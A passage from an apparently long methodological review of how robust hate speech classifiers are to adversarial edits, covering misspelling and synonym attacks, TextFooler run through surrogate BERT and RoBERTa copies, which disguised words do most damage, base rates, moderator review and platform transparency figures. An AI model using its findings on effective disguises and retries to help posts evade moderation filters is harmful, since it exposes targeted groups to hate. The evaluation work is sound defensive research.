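| Test attack | No extra training | Three methods | All six methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar words chosen by embedding (trained) | 0.883 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Checklist edits (trained) | 0.894 | 0.910 | 0.906 |
| New messages by a language model (trained) | 0.933 | 0.943 | 0.942 |
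| Synonyms from a dictionary (not trained) | 0.877 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Misspellings (not trained) | 0.870 | 0.862 | 0.876 |
| Random word edits (not trained) | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.889 |

("Trained" and "not trained" refer to the middle version. Mou and Lee call the scores precision, but they are probably recall.)

The middle version gained an average of 0.009 on the three methods it had trained with and lost 0.001 on the other three. Training thus helped slightly against the familiar methods, but there is no sign that the benefit carried over to the unfamiliar ones, even though one of them replaces words with synonyms much as a familiar method does. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a new kind of attack, let alone one designed against it.

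The comparison with other detectors has a related flaw, because Mou and Lee gave none of the older models the extra training. They report an advantage of up to 3.1 points over the best of these models under attack. This largest gap occurs under Checklist edits, where their detector scores 0.910 and the best older model scores 0.879. Their detector scores 0.894 without the extra training, so that training accounts for about half of the gap. Chai and colleagues likewise train their combined detector on messages that they manipulated with existing attack methods, and comparisons with an ordinary classifier should take that into account.

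Robustness can also fail to carry over from one dataset to another. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, attacked three language models on three sets of tweets, labelled for irony, hate and offensiveness. They then retrained the models with manipulated tweets from the irony set.

| Model | Irony, before | Irony, after | Hate, before | Hate, after | Offensive, before | Offensive, after |
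|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 14.9% | 70.1% | 12.0% | 18.9% | 6.8% | 12.9% |
| BERT | 12.7% | 78.4% | 13.4% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 16.7% |
| CNERG | 11.0% | 63.0% | 11.9% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 11.8% |

After retraining, accuracy under attack rose by 52 to 66 points on the irony tweets and by 6 to 9 points on the other two datasets. Omar and Mohaisen attribute this gap to the difference in data. But they seem to have tested the retrained models on irony tweets already manipulated to fool the old models, and to have run new attacks on the other two datasets. A new attack can search for the retrained model's remaining weaknesses, so it would lower accuracy more even on the same data. Separating the two explanations would require new attacks on the retrained models using irony tweets.

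### What has to match

A fair comparison requires more than two papers with the same score in their headings.

| Condition | What a mismatch can do |
|---|---|
| Clean performance | A classifier that catches little hate to begin with has little to lose |
| Threshold | A classifier that flags more of everything can look harder to get past |
| Preprocessing | A step that undoes one kind of edit makes that attack look harmless |
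| Class ratio | F1 and accuracy change although the classifier makes errors at the same rates |
| Label definition | One test counts an insult as hate and the other does not |
| Classifier the messages were altered against | Messages made to fool one classifier may not fool another |
| Training on the same attack | One classifier has practised for the test |
| Attack budget | One attacker gets more edits or more queries |

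When comparing two classifiers, it makes more sense to set each threshold so that both have the same false-alarm rate on clean legitimate messages than to use the same threshold for both. A score of 0.37 from one classifier has no fixed relation to a score of 0.37 from another. The choice of threshold matters more for some detectors than for others. Becker and colleagues found that TweetHate's F1 score barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, while the F1 scores of two older BERT models dropped sharply outside a narrow range.

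Preprocessing can determine which classifier appears more robust. Gröndahl and colleagues removed all spaces from the training and test messages of their two character models, so changes in spacing could no longer affect them. This lowered the models' F1 scores only from 0.75 to 0.74 and 0.72.

The class ratio differs widely between datasets. About 32% of Waseem and Hovy's tweets are hateful in the version that Gröndahl and colleagues used, against 6% of Davidson's. A classifier with a hate recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 would have an F1 score of 0.84 on the first dataset and 0.61 on the second (calculated from the published class sizes). Part of the gap between the two Zhang networks' clean scores, 0.76 and 0.43, may therefore reflect the class ratio rather than how well they recognise hate. Scores also depend on how the tweets were collected, and SWE2's keyword-filtered tweets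 are easier to classify than ordinary ones.

The source of the labels can change which detector scores higher. On the *HateBench* messages, which people labelled, Becker and colleagues measured an F1 score of 0.844 for TweetHate and 0.838 for OpenAI's newer detector. On their own newly generated messages, which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled, TweetHate scored 0.824 and OpenAI's detector 0.891. They suspect that OpenAI's detector benefited because its criteria for hate were similar to those of another OpenAI model.

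Even a careful replication can compare two different measures. Becker and colleagues report that TweetHate's F1 score on the *HateBench* messages was 0.02 lower than in the original study. But the original score of 0.864 is macro F1, while their 0.844 is consistent with the precision and recall of the hateful class alone. The original study's precision and recall for that class give an F1 of 0.848, which is only 0.004 higher than the replication's score.

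The strongest example of a mismatch concerns the classifier that guides the attack. *HateBench* attacked three detectors directly and also trained local copies of each one on that detector's decisions, with one set of copies built from RoBERTa and another from BERT. It then ran TextFooler against the copies and sent the resulting messages to the real detectors.

| TextFooler ran against | Perspective | OpenAI moderation | TweetHate |
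|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The detector itself | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| A RoBERTa copy | 0.471 | 0.327 | 0.496 |
| A BERT copy | 0.378 | 0.254 | 0.208 |

TweetHate looks like the weakest of the three detectors when the messages come from RoBERTa copies and the strongest when they come from BERT copies, but under direct attack all three are about equally robust. TweetHate is itself a RoBERTa model, so a RoBERTa copy probably shares more of its weaknesses. Becker and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment on their fresh sample, where the success rates against TweetHate were 0.521 with the RoBERTa copy and 0.210 with the BERT copy.

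Attacking each classifier directly with the same budget avoids this problem. The manipulated messages then differ between classifiers, so the tester has to check each classifier's set separately to see how many messages are still hateful.

### Absolute and relative drops

Papers often summarise robustness as a drop from the clean score, and there are several ways to calculate one. In this invented example, a tester attacks two classifiers on the same 100 hateful messages:

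| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caught when clean | 90 | 50 |
| Caught under attack | 60 | 30 |
| Absolute drop in recall | 30 points | 20 points |
| Relative drop in recall | 33% | 40% |
| Missed, clean and under attack | 10 and 40 | 50 and 70 |
| Growth in misses | 4 times | 1.4 times |

B has the smaller absolute drop and A the smaller relative drop, so a paper about either one could call it more robust. B is also far better when measured by the growth in misses, since the attack quadruples A's misses. But A catches twice as many hateful messages as B under attack, which matters most to the people those messages target.

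The reversal also occurs in published results. Gröndahl and colleagues found that swapping letters lowered the logistic regression's F1 score on Wikipedia comments from 0.75 to 0.60, a drop of 15 points or 20%. The Zhang network's score on Davidson's tweets fell from 0.43 to 0.31, a drop of 12 points or 28%. The Zhang network therefore lost fewer points but a larger percentage of its original score.

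Readers can calculate any of these drops from the clean score and the score under attack, but they can't recover the two scores from a drop alone.

### What repeated runs miss

Some papers report the average and standard deviation of several runs of a test. The standard deviation usually covers only part of the uncertainty, even though it looks like a margin of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of variation in tests of language models. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, and *data noise* comes from the test using only one of many equally suitable sets of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two variances.

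If a classifier labels 85 of 100 test messages correctly, the total standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.036

or about 3.6 percentage points. Another 100 messages of the same kind could easily give an accuracy anywhere between 78% and 92%.

How much of this shows up in repeated runs depends on the classifier. Suppose a language model used as a filter classifies 80 of the 100 messages correctly in every run, misclassifies 10 in every run, and classifies each of the other 10 correctly half the time. Its average accuracy is again 85%.

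| Source of variation | Variance per message | Standard error with 100 messages |
|---|---:|---:|
| Different answers to the same message | 0.0250 | 1.6 points |
| A different set of messages | 0.1025 | 3.2 points |
| Both | 0.1275 | 3.6 points |

If the test is repeated many times on these 100 messages, the accuracy will vary by about 1.6 points, which could be mistaken for the margin of error. Averaging many runs removes this variation but only lowers the standard error from 3.6 to 3.2 points, because every run uses the same messages.

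A fine-tuned encoder normally gives a message the same score every time, so repeating a fixed attack on it produces no variation. In Mou and Lee's results under attack, Waseem and Hovy's model has a standard deviation of 0. It scored 0.874 on misspelled messages, and Mou and Lee's own detector with all six kinds of extra training scored 0.876. The standard deviation of 0 doesn't include the error from the choice of messages. With 1,000 messages, that choice gives each score a standard error of about 0.01, so the two models are effectively tied.

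Repeated runs capture the effect of only those random steps that the tester repeats. Retraining the classifier shows how much its results depend on its random starting values, and rerunning an attack that makes random edits shows how much the first result depended on chance. In a test that manipulates half of the messages, choosing a new half each time shows the effect of that choice. None of these repeats adds new messages to the test set.

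Wang found that in paired comparisons of language models, prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) is typically larger than data noise (variation from the choice of questions), so averaging several answers to each question can make a test much more sensitive. This method suits classifiers built on language models that give varying answers. If a classifier always gives the same answer, the tester needs more messages to make the test more sensitive.

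The formula also assumes that the messages are independent. The *HateBench* messages come from six short prompts, which the researchers sent to each language model several times for every identity group, so many of the messages probably resemble each other. Similar messages contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so the true standard error is probably larger than the formula gives.

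Testers can use the *bootstrap* to estimate data noise without collecting new messages. They draw 100 messages at random from the 100 in the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They calculate the difference between the two classifiers on this new set and repeat the procedure a few thousand times. The spread of the differences estimates the standard error. Testers have to keep each message's results for both classifiers together so that the comparison stays paired. If messages come in groups, such as all answers to one prompt, testers should draw whole groups.

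## From the test set to a live platform

The bootstrap estimates how much a score would change with other test messages of the same kind. Messages on a live platform differ from those in the test set because hateful ones are much rarer and the people who write them can respond to what the filter does.

### How many hateful posts contain a disguised word?

The tester chooses the share of manipulated messages, so a 50% share in a test is not an estimate of how many people disguise their posts. To set a realistic share, the tester would need to know what proportion of real hateful posts contain a disguised word. The two datasets closest to the question do not include that figure. Ye and colleagues built *NoisyHate* from altered spellings that people had used online, but they do not report how common such spellings are. The annotators of *HateDay* recorded whether a tweet was hateful and whom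 it targeted, but not whether its writer had disguised anything.

*HateDay* could still provide an estimate, because it is public and somebody could read its roughly 1,700 hateful tweets (0.7% of 240,000) and count the disguised words. Tonneau and colleagues used tweets captured ten minutes after posting, when Twitter had probably removed very few. But the count would apply only to Twitter in September 2022, and people have little reason to disguise posts on a platform that blocks few of them.

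Nobody has yet measured the share of posts that are manipulated, so any value is hypothetical. SWE2's reconstructed hate recall falls from 0.87 on clean tweets to 0.73 when every tweet contains a misspelling. If 10% of hateful posts contained one, recall would be about 0.86. This assumes that writers disguise a random selection of their posts, which is doubtful.

### Which words people disguise

Simulated attackers also have to choose which word to alter. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022), in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, asked people to make that choice. Three university graduates who were active on social media read 100 hateful tweets from Davidson's collection. They imagined trying to get each tweet past a filter, then marked and ranked the three words they would disguise. They agreed fairly well, with a score of 0.64 on a measure that also takes the ranking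 into account.

Aggarwal and Zesch turned the marked words into a ranked list. A program then disguised the highest-ranked word in each test message. They compared this list with other ways of choosing the word, using twelve kinds of disguise, four datasets, and classifiers ranging from logistic regression to DistilBERT. The table gives the average relative drop in F1 score for the hateful class.

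| Word disguised | Davidson's tweets | Waseem and Hovy's tweets | Tweets and Facebook posts | Posts on Gab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any word, at random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| A noun, verb, adjective or adverb, at random | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| A word from existing hate-word lists | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| A word that people would disguise | 0.13 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
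| A word important to a trained network | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Every word of more than three letters | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

On Davidson's tweets, words people chose did about four times as much damage as random words, and as much as words taken from inside a trained network. Aggarwal and Zesch conclude that real vulnerability is almost as high as under a white-box attack.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The list of important words came from a single LSTM, and the program used it against every classifier. An attacker who examined each classifier separately would probably do more damage. The human list was also tested only on the collection from which the annotators' 100 tweets came. About 6% of the tweets in that collection are hateful, so its test portion contains only about 150 hateful messages, too few to distinguish a drop of 0.13 from one of 0.11.

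The gap between deliberate and random choices is much larger, and it matters for tests like the one on SWE2, which disguises a listed hate word if the message contains one. Such a list works nearly as well as human choices on Davidson's tweets, which came from a search for listed hate words. Waseem and Hovy's tweets contain fewer swear words and often have no listed word to disguise, so using the list lowers F1 by only 0.01, while a better choice of word lowers it by 0.13. A tester who relied on a word list there would wrongly conclude that the classifiers hardly react to disguised words.

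The averages also include disguises that barely work. Alternating capitals lowered F1 by only 0.01 on Davidson's tweets, because most of the classifiers convert text to lower case first. The most damaging disguise lowered it by 0.17. A person who noticed which disguises work would stop using the others.

### How people spell them

*NoisyHate* uses altered spellings written by people, but a model chose which words to replace. Ye and colleagues put the spellings into toxic sentences and recruited workers to judge the results. They removed unsuitable sentences, reducing the set from 2,120 to 1,707 and then to 1,339.

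With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective detected 81.4% of the original sentences and 67.2% of the altered ones. BERT detected 55.7% of the altered ones. Ye and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but they are recall because every sentence in the set is toxic. For the same reason, the set can't be used to measure false alarms.

About 17% of the *NoisyHate* sentences that Perspective originally detected evaded it once their spellings were altered, assuming the alterations never turned a miss into a detection. The character-level search in *HateBench* succeeded against Perspective on 78% of messages. The two studies used different texts, thresholds and versions of Perspective, but much of the gap probably comes from the search. *HateBench* tried more than a hundred versions of each message on average and kept one that worked, whereas *NoisyHate* tested only one altered version of each sentence.

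Spellings that people use can be just as damaging when a program uses them in an attack. *Perturbations in the Wild*, the source of *NoisyHate*'s spellings, reports attack success rates of about 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa. Human judges also found that the altered texts kept their meaning better than TextBugger's and were harder to tell from ordinary human writing. In the published version of *NoisyHate*, Ye and colleagues argue that human alterations have characteristics that algorithms miss.

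Neither study observed people disguising their own posts. Aggarwal and Zesch had people choose which words to disguise and a program disguise them, while in *NoisyHate* a model chose the words and people supplied the spellings. Someone posting on a live platform does both, and can also see whether the post stays up.

### How rare hate is

Most test sets contain a far higher share of hateful messages than a platform does. In *HateDay*, the share of hateful tweets was 1.7% for India, 1.0% for German, 0.5% for the United States, 0.4% for English overall and 0.2% for Kenya. The lowest figures are imprecise, since the Kenyan sample of 20,000 tweets contains only 31 hateful ones. The dataset covers one day on one platform and leaves out images, videos and retweets.

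Platforms' removal counts are a poor substitute for such a sample. According to Al Jazeera's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?*, Meta's removals of hateful posts fell from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.3 million in the last quarter of 2025 on Facebook, and from 7.4 million to 1.3 million on Instagram. During that time, Meta moved away from actively searching for hate speech and relied more on users' reports, so removals would have fallen even if people had posted as much hate as before.

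TikTok said that it removed 96.3% of hateful content in the same quarter before anybody reported it, but this figure has a different problem. If it is a percentage of the content that TikTok eventually removed, as such figures usually are, it leaves out all the hate that neither the company nor its users found, so disguised posts missed by both would not lower it.

### What low prevalence does to precision

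Suppose that a platform receives N messages and a share π of them is hateful. With hate recall h, the filter correctly flags πhN messages. With a false-alarm rate f, it also flags (1 − π)fN legitimate ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

The reconstructed values for SWE2 on clean tweets are h = 0.87 and f = 0.005. For a million messages, they give:

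| Share of hateful messages | Hateful, flagged | Legitimate, flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 16.7% (SWE2's test set) | 145,000 | 4,167 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 8,700 | 4,950 | 0.64 |
| 0.7% (*HateDay* average) | 6,090 | 4,965 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 870 | 4,995 | 0.15 |

The filter's error rates are the same in every row. On the test set, 97% of its flags are correct, but on a platform where one message in a thousand is hateful, only about 15% are.

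Manipulation has a much smaller effect on precision. If misspellings lowered recall to 0.73 and the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.5%, precision at 1% prevalence would fall from 0.64 to 0.60. A higher false-alarm rate lowers precision far more. The baseline in the SWE2 test had a reconstructed recall of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 3.9% on clean tweets, which would give it a precision of 0.20 at the same prevalence.

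The false-alarm rate itself is probably also higher on real traffic. Most of the legitimate tweets in SWE2's test set had passed a filter against hate words and negative sentiment, while on Twitter many people swear at each other without attacking a group. Tonneau and colleagues found that, of the 50 tweets the best detector scored highest in each language and country, on average 32% were offensive but not hateful.

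If SWE2's error rates held for the Indian tweets in *HateDay*, where hate is most common, the formula would give a precision of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.81 for the hateful class. The best F1 score any detector reached on these tweets was 0.47, the highest for any language or country. Tonneau and colleagues did not test SWE2, but most of the detectors they tested were newer.

Average precision was 9.4% on *HateDay*, against 40% on academic datasets. The academic datasets overstate how well a detector would work on a platform, but part of the gap is because hate is rarer in *HateDay*, which by itself lowers average precision.

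### Human reviewers

With so many wrong flags, a platform may prefer to send flagged posts to moderators. A moderator who sees a disguised post can still recognise and remove it, so for the manipulation to succeed, the writer has to keep the post out of the review queue.

Suppose a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.9 and sends those between 0.5 and 0.9 to moderators. A misspelling that lowers a hateful post's score from 0.95 to 0.6 counts as a successful attack in a test with a threshold of 0.9, but on the platform it only delays the removal. If the misspelling lowers the score to 0.4, the post stays up unless somebody reports it.

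Lowering the review threshold catches more disguised posts but gives moderators more to read. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that, with the best public detectors, moderators would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate. For English alone, that is 5.1 million tweets a day. If moderators read only the highest-scoring 1%, they would catch 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Platforms also have private detectors, account histories and user reports, so their moderators may be able to catch as much while reading less.

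### People who try again

A robustness test usually counts each message once, but a person whose post disappears can change it and post it again. Suppose that each attempt has a 27% chance of getting past the filter, which is SWE2's miss rate when every tweet contains a misspelling. If the attempts are independent, meaning that earlier removals don't change the chance of the next attempt, the filter catches all three with probability

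0.73 × 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.39

The filter lets 61% of the messages through within three attempts. Its recall is still 0.73 per attempt, but only 0.39 per writer who tries up to three times.

Real attempts are not independent. Some messages are easier to disguise than others, and many of the easy ones get through on the first attempt. If half of the messages had a 50% chance per attempt and the other half a 4% chance, the average would still be 27%, but only about 50% would get through within three attempts. Reposting the same text would achieve nothing against a filter that always gives it the same score. But writers can learn from each removal, which raises their chances. A platform that suspends repeat offenders limits the number of attempts, much as a query limit does in a test.

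Writers also have a reason to disguise only the posts the filter catches. In the SWE2 test, according to reconstructed error counts, SWE2 misses 210 of about 1,670 hateful tweets when they are clean and 448 when they are misspelled. Suppose everyone posts the clean version first and the misspelled version only if the first is removed. A tweet then gets through if SWE2 misses either version.

If all 210 clean misses are among the 448, then 448 tweets (27%) get through; if none are, 658 (39%) do. These figures are calculated from the reconstructed errors. A test that alters a random share of the tweets can't produce a miss rate above 27% on average, so it may underestimate how many tweets people can get through with a single retry.

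### Posts that many people see

Hate recall counts every hateful post equally, whether ten people see it or a million. Suppose a filter catches nine of ten hateful posts. If those nine would have had 1,000 views each and the tenth gets 91,000, the filter has a recall of 0.90 but prevents only 9% of the potential views.

Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms aim to reduce views of harmful content, which arguably reflect the harm better than the number of posts does. They had no view data for their tweets. They also cite a survey in which two thirds of social media users said they often encounter hate speech, even though fewer than 2% of tweets in any of their own samples were hateful. Recommendation algorithms that spread hateful posts more widely could explain part of this difference. Removal speed also affects views, because a post that a moderator deletes after a day may already have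 reached most of its audience.

### A filter and a vocabulary that change

A platform can retrain its filter on disguised posts that moderators have removed, and Perspective's updates show that this can make old alterations ineffective. Writers can then invent new spellings or insults. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech that changes over time and found that fixed and time-sensitive test sets produced different results for the models. A robustness score therefore needs two dates, one for the classifier and one for the manipulated messages. Running last year's messages against this year's filter mainly tests whether the platform has adapted to the old alterations.

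### What platforms have to publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must break these figures down by official language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out the reporting template, which requires accuracy, precision and recall for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. The largest platforms' first reports in this format cover July to December 2025.

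*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the transparency reports of eight platforms. The overall figures show how little can be learned from accuracy alone, but they cover everything the platforms moderate automatically, including spam, nudity and scams, and not just hate speech.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
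|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most 2% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

(The last column is a calculation from the published figures. It assumes that a platform's three scores describe the same set of decisions, and divides the error rate by (1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision.)

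Facebook reports an accuracy of 1.00 and a recall of 0.52, so its systems missed nearly half of the violating content without any visible effect on accuracy. YouTube reports a recall of 0.0015, and a program that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy as its systems, to three decimals. This recall is so low that YouTube may have defined the term in an unusual way.

When hateful messages are rare, attacks on a hate speech filter barely lower its accuracy. If 0.1% of messages are hateful, a filter with SWE2's error rates has an accuracy of 0.9949. If every hateful message evaded the filter, its accuracy would be 0.9940. Switching the filter off would raise accuracy to 0.9990, because there would be no false alarms.

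The platforms' figures can't be compared with each other either. The scores for X and TikTok imply that most of the content they measured broke the rules, which can't be true of all posts there. Both platforms may have tested mainly on content that their systems or users had already flagged. Such a sample would leave out most of the violations that nobody noticed, so TikTok's recall of 0.94 is not evidence that it finds a larger share of violations than Facebook. Snapchat's scores cannot all come from one set of decisions, since they would require 145% of the content to break the rules. They may be averages over several classifiers or countries.

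The template may have encouraged this. It includes recall "for automatically removed content", although recall depends on the violating content a system left up. Its accuracy section does not specify how to draw a sample or who should label it. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* had called the accuracy information published under the Act essentially meaningless, and argued that platforms already calculate better figures for their own use. The harmonised reports now include precision and recall, but without the underlying counts outsiders can't tell what most of these figures measure.

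The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official languages, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead.

The template's accuracy section does not mention manipulated content. A platform's recall includes disguised posts only if its sample contains some and the people who label the sample recognise them. Even then, the report does not show them separately from other content. To publish recall under manipulation, a platform would have to label disguised posts separately, or alter a labelled sample and run its classifiers on both versions, but the template requires neither.
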